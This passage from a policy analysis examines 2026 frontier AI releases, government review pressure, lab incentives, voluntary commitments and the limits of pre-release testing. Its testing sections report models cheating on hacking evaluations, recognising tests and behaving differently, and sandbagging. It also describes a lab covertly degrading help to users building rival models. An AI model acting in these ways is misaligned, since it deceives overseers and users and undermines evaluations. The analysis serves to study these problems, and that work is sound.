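CAISI tested the models while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman said the company made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He thought such testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next one to go more smoothly. Without knowing what changed, outsiders cannot tell whether the review made GPT-5.6 safer or mostly reassured the reviewers.

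OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. Google's later restricted stages for Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon also lasted 13 days. That may be a coincidence, or officials and companies may have come to expect a stage of about two weeks.

The government has described its role in contradictory ways. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide on timing. A week earlier, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The statements are compatible in a narrow sense, since Fable 5 was under a legal order at the time and GPT-5.6 never was. But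 a lab planning its next launch would probably pay more attention to what happened to Fable 5 than to the White House's statement.

On paper, OpenAI could have declined the request or released the models against advice, and nobody publicly threatened it with a penalty. It did neither, so these options were not tested.

### Meta's delay

Meta came closer to declining. The administration had been pressing the company by confidential email to let the government review its models, and this became public on 23 June only because four people told the New York Times. Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026) summarises the Times report, which described Meta as the only major American developer without a testing agreement. Meta told Reuters it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon.

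Sixteen days later, Meta released a new model, Muse Spark 1.1, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Neither Meta nor the government appears to have announced a signed testing agreement, then or since. Meta attended the August meeting on the review framework and signed September's joint commitment, but neither is an agreement to give CAISI unreleased models.

As far as the public record shows, Meta suffered no penalty for the delay. This is weak evidence that a lab can put off an agreement and still launch, because Meta never refused and said it wanted to sign. Its model also gave officials less to worry about. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 trailed Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 on a coding leaderboard. Officials might react differently if a lab with no agreement were about to release a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

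### The same request before and after a shutdown

Suppose a government official emails a lab, politely asking it to limit its next launch to a few approved customers for two weeks. The official says the decision is entirely the lab's, and means it.

In one version of the story, no government has ever taken an AI model off the market. The lab thinks the delay would cost $100 million in sales and a shutdown would cost $600 million in sales and broken contracts. It puts the chance that refusing would lead to a shutdown at 1 per cent, so refusing carries an expected loss of $6 million. The lab declines unless it sees some other benefit in waiting.

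In the other version, the email arrives two weeks after the government shut down a rival's model. The lab now puts the chance of a shutdown at 25 per cent, which raises the expected loss from refusing to $150 million, so it agrees to wait. With these invented figures, the lab gives in whenever it thinks the chance is above one in six.

The official sincerely wrote the same words both times, so how voluntary the request is must depend partly on what the lab can reasonably expect to happen if it refuses. Even if the White House truthfully says that labs don't need its permission, a lab can be right to think that refusing the request would be dangerous.

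A lab that agrees to a request after a rival's models are shut down may not be acting out of fear. It may conclude from the shutdown that its own safeguards need more work, or that officials know of a danger it has missed, and welcome two more weeks of testing. OpenAI's motive could have been fear or this kind of concern about safety. It began cooperating before Anthropic's models went offline, which suggests that it saw some value in working with the government. But the request to restrict the launch came afterwards, and OpenAI said openly that this was not how it wanted to release models. Nextgov reports that uncertainty about the order against Anthropic shaped how other companies approached their launches.

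The government could make the request voluntary again without giving up the power to shut models down. It would have to commit publicly to using that power only against a defined danger, and never because a lab had declined a review. If the lab in the example believed that commitment, it would have no reason to connect the email with its rival's shutdown.

### Whether the threat does more good than harm

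If labs can decline a review without penalty, the most careless lab has the most reason to decline, because it has the most to lose from a thorough test. Careful labs also suffer, since they can lose customers to less careful rivals while they wait. A credible threat of a penalty for declining addresses both problems. No licensing law backs the American review, so the possibility of an export order may be the only thing that gives it force.

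The events of June offer some support for this. Within 18 days of the order, Anthropic had a new classifier and had promised the government wider access to future models. OpenAI, which had not received an order, delayed its launch and made a change in response to officials' concerns. Britain has no comparable power, and its institute could not insist on testing Mythos 5.1.

The main objection to the threat is how the government uses it. A threat improves behaviour only if a lab knows what it must do to avoid the penalty. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before launch, and the order came anyway, so other labs could not be sure that taking part in a review would protect them. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what standard he had applied and whether his department had assessed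 other models against it. They also asked whether the department had first requested a voluntary pause from Anthropic, and what would persuade the department to restore access.

Others considered the arrangement a form of licensing. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an informal licensing system with no consistent rules. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" when the White House decided not to publish its framework. Under a formal licensing system, officials would at least have to tell an applicant why they had turned it down, and the applicant could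 normally appeal.

Unwritten rules also make favouritism possible and very hard to detect. Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon over its designation as a "supply-chain risk", which it considered retaliation for refusing to relax limits on military uses of its models. An observer might suspect that the June order had less to do with jailbreaks than with that dispute. They might also suspect that OpenAI got gentler treatment because it had reportedly offered the government a 5 per cent stake, though Altman said the reports contained many inaccuracies.

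The public evidence for either suspicion is thin. The government held back both companies' models, one company's for 18 days and the other's for 13, and Amazon's report gave it a separate reason to act against Anthropic. The more serious problem is that the government has published nothing that would let anyone rule out favouritism, so even a fair official could not show that a rival would have been treated the same way.

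The threat could also discourage people from reporting weaknesses. Fable 5 was offline within days of Amazon's finding. A company that sells access to another lab's model, or depends on it, now has a reason to hesitate before reporting a similar finding. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, but a lab without such an agreement might prefer not to search for them thoroughly.

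Much of this harm comes from the secrecy rather than the threat. The government could keep a power to withdraw dangerous models and still publish the grounds for using it, the evidence required and a way to appeal. Anthropic asked for roughly this on the day it lost access to its models, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. Congress would have to pass such a law, and the administration would have to stop claiming that its reviews are purely voluntary.

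Until then, the threat depends on an untested reading of export law. If a court decided that using a hosted model is not an export, officials would lose the tool they used in June, and labs could decline a review with much less risk. The customer's lawsuit might have settled the question, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the suit was filed, and the court may no longer need to decide.

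## Why labs restrict their models, and when they would stop

The last premise in the argument for restricting release is that developers will keep restricting their models even when doing so loses them money or a competitive lead. Labs usually cite safety as the reason for holding a model back, but they also benefit in other ways. Their reasons matter because only some motives would lead a lab to keep restricting a model despite a serious loss of sales.

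### What a lab gains by holding back

The best evidence that labs want to prevent harm is that they sometimes accept losses they could have avoided. Anthropic's own rules did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, yet it went nine weeks without offering a model of that class for general sale. It gave up less revenue than this suggests, because more than fifty organisations, including some of the world's largest companies, had the model and were due to pay for it once their credits ran out.

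Labs also want to avoid blame. If criminals used a new model to shut down a hospital's computers, the lab could face lawsuits, and reporters would ask what its testers had known. It is unclear how much a court would make the lab pay. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), signed in Paris that November, governments recognised that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. Liability is a plausible motive, but a company has little reason to mention it when announcing a product.

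Restraint can also earn goodwill from officials. Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US government". Three days later, the Commerce Department forced the model offline. Cooperation did not protect the company, but the shutdown probably made other labs value goodwill more, since they had seen what officials could do.

A lab may lack the processors to serve a large model to everyone. Anthropic charged two and a half times as much for Mythos Preview as it later charged for Fable 5. The higher price could reflect a shortage of computing power in April, or it could reflect large companies' willingness to pay a high price for the best available tool for finding flaws.

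Publicity, the motive Willison suspected in April, explains why a lab would announce a model it is withholding, but it explains less well why the lab would keep withholding the model after press coverage fades. Protection from distillation is a longer-lasting motive. Fable 5's safeguards against distillation protect Anthropic's investment, and they also serve containment, because a rival could sell a distilled copy without the safeguards.

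The event that ends a restriction can help to tell these motives apart. A lab worried about harm should widen access when its safeguards improve, while one short of processors should do so when more arrive. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic made this change in August to reduce false alarms. It loosened the blocks that inconvenienced many people for little benefit and kept those covering the most dangerous work. A lab that cared about both harm and customers would probably do the same.

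### The limits on building rival AI

Another of Fable 5's restrictions shows how hard it can be to separate safety from commercial interests. At launch, Anthropic made the model less effective at helping people build frontier language models, for example with designing the systems that train them or the chips they run on. In a system card passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic explained that recent models could accelerate their own development and that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service. Anthropic wrote that enforcing those terms through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

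Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a long document, but unlike Fable 5's other safeguards, this one did not notify users when it intervened. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the methods Anthropic listed, which included rewriting the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal activations and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. A researcher comparing two ways of training a model could have received poor code for one of them and wrongly concluded that the method was bad.

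*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the day after the launch that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". By then the company had backed down. In a statement to WIRED, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it apologised and admitted that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic said that the system would now visibly pass such requests to Opus 4.8, and it revised the system card on 11 June. The limits remained, although Willison thought the company should drop them entirely.

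The safety reason has some force, because if AI can speed up the development of better AI, giving that ability to careless developers could bring dangerous models sooner. But Anthropic's staff were using its models heavily for programming, so the limits slowed competitors without slowing Anthropic. A lab that considers itself more careful than its rivals can sincerely regard its lead as a safety measure, but any lab can consider itself more careful, and the lead is also worth a lot of money.

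Both motives favoured the same restriction, so we can learn little from this case about which would matter more if they conflicted. The case does show how quickly pressure from users can change a safeguard. Giving up the secrecy was a real concession by Anthropic, because someone who knows their request was flagged can try rewording it.

### When waiting pays

A lab may release a model early because other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose a lab can launch a finished model now or wait three months. Waiting would cost it 100 in sales and prevent 1,000 of expected harm. The lab would bear 5 per cent of that harm, or 50, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest. The lab therefore gains 50 by launching now, even though the total expected harm is ten times the value of the sales.

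Now suppose an early launch would probably provoke government action, such as an export order, at an expected cost to the lab of 60. Waiting then saves the lab 110 and costs it 100, so it waits.

Then a rival launches an equally capable model. Waiting now costs the lab 150, because customers who might have waited sign with the rival. Waiting also prevents less harm, say 200, because attackers can use the rival's model, and the lab's own share of that harm is only 10.

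| Situation | What waiting saves the lab | What waiting costs the lab | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government action, no rival | 50 | 100 | Release |
| Government action likely | 50 + 60 = 110 | 100 | Wait |
| Government action likely, rival already selling | 10 + 60 = 70 | 150 | Release |

A lab that cares about other people waits more readily, but a rival can change its decision too. If the lab gives other people's losses 6 per cent of the weight it gives its own, that concern adds 57 to the value of waiting in the first situation, and the lab waits without government pressure. Once the rival is selling, waiting achieves much less, so the same concern adds only about 11 and the lab releases its model.

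Stronger liability would help up to a point. With no rival and no threat from the government, the lab would wait if it had to bear more than 10 per cent of the harm. With the rival in the market, it would wait only if it had to bear more than 45 per cent, even with the threat of government action. Making the rival face the same threat would be more effective. If the rival then waited too, the lab would be back in the second situation.

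### Races between many labs

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far competition could reduce safety. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

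A disaster is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means winning depends mostly on ability, and a low μ means a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. It also makes its own AI riskier by ε, which matters in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the cost, ε/*n*. This gives:

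*s* = μ/(*en*)

If the formula gives a number above 1, teams choose complete safety. When there are two teams and both μ and enmity (*e*) equal 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, the risk disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know their own capability, whether or not they also know their rivals'. In the example with two teams and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent in both cases. When all capabilities are public, the leading team lowers its safety just enough that competing isn't worthwhile for the second team. It has to lower its safety further when its lead is smaller.

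These percentages don't carry over to the release of today's AI models. They come from a model of a single race with one winner and one disaster that ruins everything, whereas several labs sell similar products at once and launch new ones every few weeks. A lab that skips a two-week review gains two weeks of sales, which is much less than permanent victory. The general pattern still suggests that labs will find restraint harder when they have more competitors, when they mind losing more, and when public rankings show a rival close behind.

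Teams in this model cannot make binding promises. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a race in which developers can act alone or join an agreement to develop safely. They found that punishing everyone who takes risks could suppress useful innovation, whereas punishing only those who break a voluntary promise gave good results in all the short races they studied. They assume that somebody can detect and punish a broken promise.

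In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies also asked the US government, in a signed statement, to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Their request suggests they doubt that their own companies could slow down alone.

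### How well companies keep their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the eight commitments that companies began making to the Biden administration in 2023. They divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence in each of 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

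The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first signatories, came last with 13.

Companies tended to score well on promises that required little sacrifice. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and none got full marks. The average for this commitment is 17 per cent in the paper's summary and 22.9 per cent in its results section, but only the lower figure fits the scores reported for individual companies.

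A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it does not prove that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a lab guards its weights could help a thief. But a rival deciding whether to wait cannot safely rely on a promise if, like the researchers, it cannot see whether others are keeping it.

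The scores only cover events up to 2024, and labs have since published some safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a model card, the document that reports a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model.

Companies have also loosened the rules they set for themselves. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, they promised to publish frameworks with limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To use the clause, OpenAI must meet several conditions, including publicly acknowledging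 the change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. It argued that stopping alone would do little good while competitors went ahead. Both changes fit the payoff example, in which a rival's launch leaves a developer with less to gain from waiting and more to lose.

Defenders of voluntary promises can argue that even partial compliance changes what companies do. Five companies had agreed to government testing within three years of the first promises, which gives this argument some support, although governments were also pressing for access. Wang and colleagues found that the first group to sign scored 69 per cent on average and the second group 45 per cent, but they suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the difference would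 have existed without any promise.

The value of partial compliance also depends on what labs have promised to do. A lab that guards its weights makes its own model harder to steal, whatever its competitors do, but withholding a dangerous capability prevents much less harm if a competitor is selling the same thing.

Labs therefore seem likely to keep restrictions that last a few weeks, especially when the government is watching. There is much less evidence that they would keep a long and costly restriction while a competitor took their customers. The best evidence that a lab might is Anthropic's decision on 30 November to pause the general release of new advanced models while Google and OpenAI were selling strong ones. But by early December the pause was only days old, and no rival had seriously tested it.

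### The Paris Call

If careful labs lose customers to labs that do not wait, they could solve the problem by all promising to wait. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, shows their progress so far. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI signed it.

Several of the most important competitors did not sign the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China were absent from the signatories, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The list of signatories was also still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but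 omits the company Sakana AI.

On the same day, Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to the public. Signing would not have obliged it to wait, because the declaration sets no shared limit on risk and no date by which companies must act. Developers promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, but the text does not specify when they should do so. They also agree to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a lab can continue much as before.

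The declaration's strongest promise is to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This adds little where a standard is already compulsory. It could matter more where an authority recognises a voluntary standard, since signatories would then have promised to follow rules that the law does not impose. The promise requires nothing of signatories in a country whose authorities have not established or recognised any standards.

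The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) does more to help companies see what others are doing. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format and to share information about serious incidents. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration also lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but it creates no body to carry it out. Developers also promise to disclose what their models can do. Under Armstrong and colleagues' model, this could be risky, because a leader that sees a rival close behind may cut its precautions. Sharing evidence about safeguards should be less risky, since a lab that can see its rivals taking precautions has less reason to drop its own.

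There is no set penalty for breaking the pledge, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement. In the race that Han and colleagues modelled, voluntary promises worked because breaking them carried a penalty.

The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in late September covers more of the main American competitors, including Google and Meta. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that, besides the promised audits and internal controls, each company agreed to set up a board committee to review the auditors' findings. These steps could reveal a careless company, but each company still decides when to release a model. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to its text, turning the steps into law may make sense over time. A law that also covered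 release decisions could give every American lab the same reason to wait, but it would influence developers in China much less.

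## Whether testing finds the danger before release

The argument for restricting release depends first on the developer recognising a dangerous capability before release. Testers have to find out what the model can do and compare the result with a threshold, and then the developer has to decide what to release. Each step can fail. Testers may stop before they find a dangerous capability, a vague threshold may leave them unsure whether a capability counts, or managers may know about the danger but trust their safeguards too much.

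### Drawing out what a model can do

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it too little time, gave it the wrong tools or used a version that refuses the task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much the amount of computing matters. Its *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete hacking tasks that would take a human expert about 2 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks of about 14 hours at the same rate. No model completed the institute's 32-step network attack with less than 30 million tokens.

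AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same amount. If a doubling adds 5 percentage points, for example, going from 40 to 60 per cent takes 16 times as many tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's study of seven models, reports no plateau across the budgets it covers. An attacker with a valuable target could spend more on it than a tester spends on one task, so a test result is often a lower limit on what the model can do.

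Safety training can also hide an ability by making the model refuse. OpenAI has a 60-question multiple-choice test of the hands-on knowledge needed to create a biological threat. GPT-5.4 scored 65 per cent, or 83.8 per cent with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI uses the experts' score of 80 per cent as a guide, so whether the model was above or below it depended on how refusals were counted. Developers can avoid much of this problem by testing a version without the safety training, as Anthropic does for its biology tests.

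Test results also depend on the choice of tasks. To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave its models 50 kinds of crash in an old version of Firefox and asked them to turn one into working attack code, with five attempts for each kind. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised the two bugs as promising and spent its effort on them, but lacked the skill to exploit them.

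Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the evaluation software for the answer. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI reads test records by hand, which is slow, so that cheating doesn't inflate its published results. Cheating also significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another organisation that tests AI models.

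### What Mythos Preview could do

Many existing hacking tests were too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave it 35 challenges from professional security competitions, and it solved every one in all ten attempts. In AI Security Institute tests, it succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Even with a small token budget, it always solved the six longest tasks in another set, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. A perfect score sets a minimum for a model's ability but doesn't show how much more it can do.

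The institute's simulated attacks were harder. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish one on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network on the way to the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with such equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests in May of a newer version of the model. This version completed the 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 in April, though with so few attempts the rise could be partly luck. It also completed the industrial attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

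*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses public evidence to estimate the size of the advance. It combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures the ability to write exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had considered the two models equal because they were looking at results for an early internal version of Mythos Preview. That version was close to GPT-5.5, so a reviewer who tested only it would have missed much of the danger.

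The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 organisations, reports of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the organisations were also spending much more on finding flaws, helped by Anthropic's usage credits, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. Epoch AI also points to curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, where Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was more advanced than earlier tools. However, curl may have had few flaws left for any model to find, so this result is a poor basis for comparing them.

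The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's main reason for withholding the model, its skill at turning flaws into attacks. It gives less support for stopping people from using the model to search for flaws, which Anthropic allowed the public to do with Fable 5.1 in September.

### When a result counts as dangerous

OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol against a written threshold. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model's hacking ability is High if, for example, the model can automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. It is Critical if the model can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

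To check for Critical ability, OpenAI had Sol look for flaws in widely used, well-protected programs. Sol had a large computing budget and software that let it follow many leads at once for several days. A separate system checked whether each crash was a real security problem. OpenAI's launch announcement names the browsers Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, among the targets. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, such as ways to read or change protected memory, but it did not independently produce a full chain of linked exploits that would complete an attack. OpenAI found that Sol searched widely but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work. It rated Sol High rather than Critical.

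OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark thresholds cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. In one example, Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI researchers using the specially trained GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could chain to escape the browser's sandbox. This is consistent with Sol's rating, because the researchers used a different model and the Critical threshold concerns what a model can do without human help. But criminals would also work with the model, so testing what it can do alone may understate the risk of misuse.

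OpenAI's next model, Astra, did cross the threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability. By 1 September, it had firmly concluded that Astra had it, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored perfectly on a benchmark of known V8 flaws, but OpenAI worried that those flaws had appeared in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than Sol. Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In other tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

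The threshold does not specify how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI's published examples of full attacks involve one browser and one operating system. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but another company could have read the same words and rated Astra High.

A numerical threshold can be just as hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to watch for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, for instance by doubling the pace of progress. Its measurements suggested that its models had improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where analysts placed the change in trend. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because its staff had used the model heavily in their daily work and it did not seem close to being able to replace them as researchers and engineers. The company also attributed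 the faster progress to human research. It could not publish the details behind this claim, but it gave external reviewers more information. It was less confident in the decision than it had been for any earlier model.

A developer may still release a model that has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level, yet OpenAI put it on sale on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. The company relied on stronger safeguards and on limits on access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. On one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. In April, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release, although it considered the risk of catastrophe low. Once a developer has recognised a danger, the safety of a release depends largely on how well the developer judges its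 own safeguards.

### Biology

Biological risks are harder to test because the dangerous work happens in a laboratory, and testers cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon. Instead, they use written plans, expert opinion and harmless laboratory tasks. Anthropic has a lower threshold for models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and a higher one for models that could help expert teams create new weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes. Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos Preview crossed the lower threshold but applied strong safeguards anyway.

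Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the higher threshold. More than a dozen experts graded the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median grade was 2, for specific information that would save an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the grade for rare insights that a world-leading expert could offer. Anthropic also asked biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise to write instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked for 18 errors, each of which would make the procedure fail.

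| AI model used | People | Average fatal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 errors as notable, and Mythos Preview's average was well above that. But the groups were small, and people using Opus 4.6 did worse than those using its predecessor. The predecessor's group had four days for the task instead of three, which may explain part of the gap. A difference of one or two errors is therefore weak evidence about the models. Even someone with perfect instructions would still have to do the difficult laboratory work.

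Hong and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly change whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence about laboratory skill than a written plan, but it covered only novices and models from mid-2025. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had newer models, and Anthropic was about to start using Mythos Preview internally. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

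Anthropic has since become less confident. In June, its system card for Mythos 5 called the finding that the model was below the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. The threshold is defined by significant help to such groups, so the judgement depends on how much help counts as significant. Anthropic had admitted in April that on a very literal reading many models already gave "significant help", and said it would probably revise the wording.

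In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below the higher threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden large advance beforehand. His doubt is reasonable because the laboratory trial involved much older models and the faster tests rely heavily on judgement. Developers can reduce the risk from a wrong result by applying strong safeguards before they are sure a model needs them. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High risk in biology, although Sol scored below the expert mark on one laboratory test (43.5 per cent against 54) and above it on another (48.0 per cent against 36.4).

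### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Because a model can suspect a test without saying so, researchers have since looked for signs of suspicion in its internal computations.

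Anthropic checked whether Mythos Preview could tell when it was being tested, using a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short written descriptions. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed signs that it recognised a test, and in most of these the model did not say so. Another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In records of real programming work by Anthropic's staff, about 0.3 per cent of turns showed such signs, or seven of some 2,700. The simulated conversations were much more dramatic than the programming work, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

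A model's recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic checked whether it did in an early version of Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal patterns associated with being tested. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. It still misbehaved less than Anthropic's earlier models did without any suppression. Ordinary tests had therefore made that version look somewhat safer than it was, but they had not hidden completely different behaviour.

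In tests for dangerous capabilities, the main worry is that a model could deliberately do badly to avoid new restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic had another Claude model check 1,000 records from Mythos Preview's capability tests, and a researcher then read the 20 most suspicious. Only one showed anything resembling sandbagging. Mythos Preview had found the answers to a prediction task and could have submitted a nearly perfect result, but it submitted a worse one to avoid being suspected of cheating. This suggests that sandbagging had little effect on the results, unless it was too subtle for the checking model to notice.

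A model could also choose to do harm so rarely that a short test would probably miss it. Anthropic asked models to take a harmless action 1 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview never took the action in 4,000 attempts without help choosing at random. When Anthropic suggested a method for doing so, the model took the action 18 times, still less than half the requested rate. Mythos Preview therefore seems poor at this strategy, but later models may be better.

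Testing can miss bad behaviour even without deception. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about how its models behave.

### How many dangerous models pass

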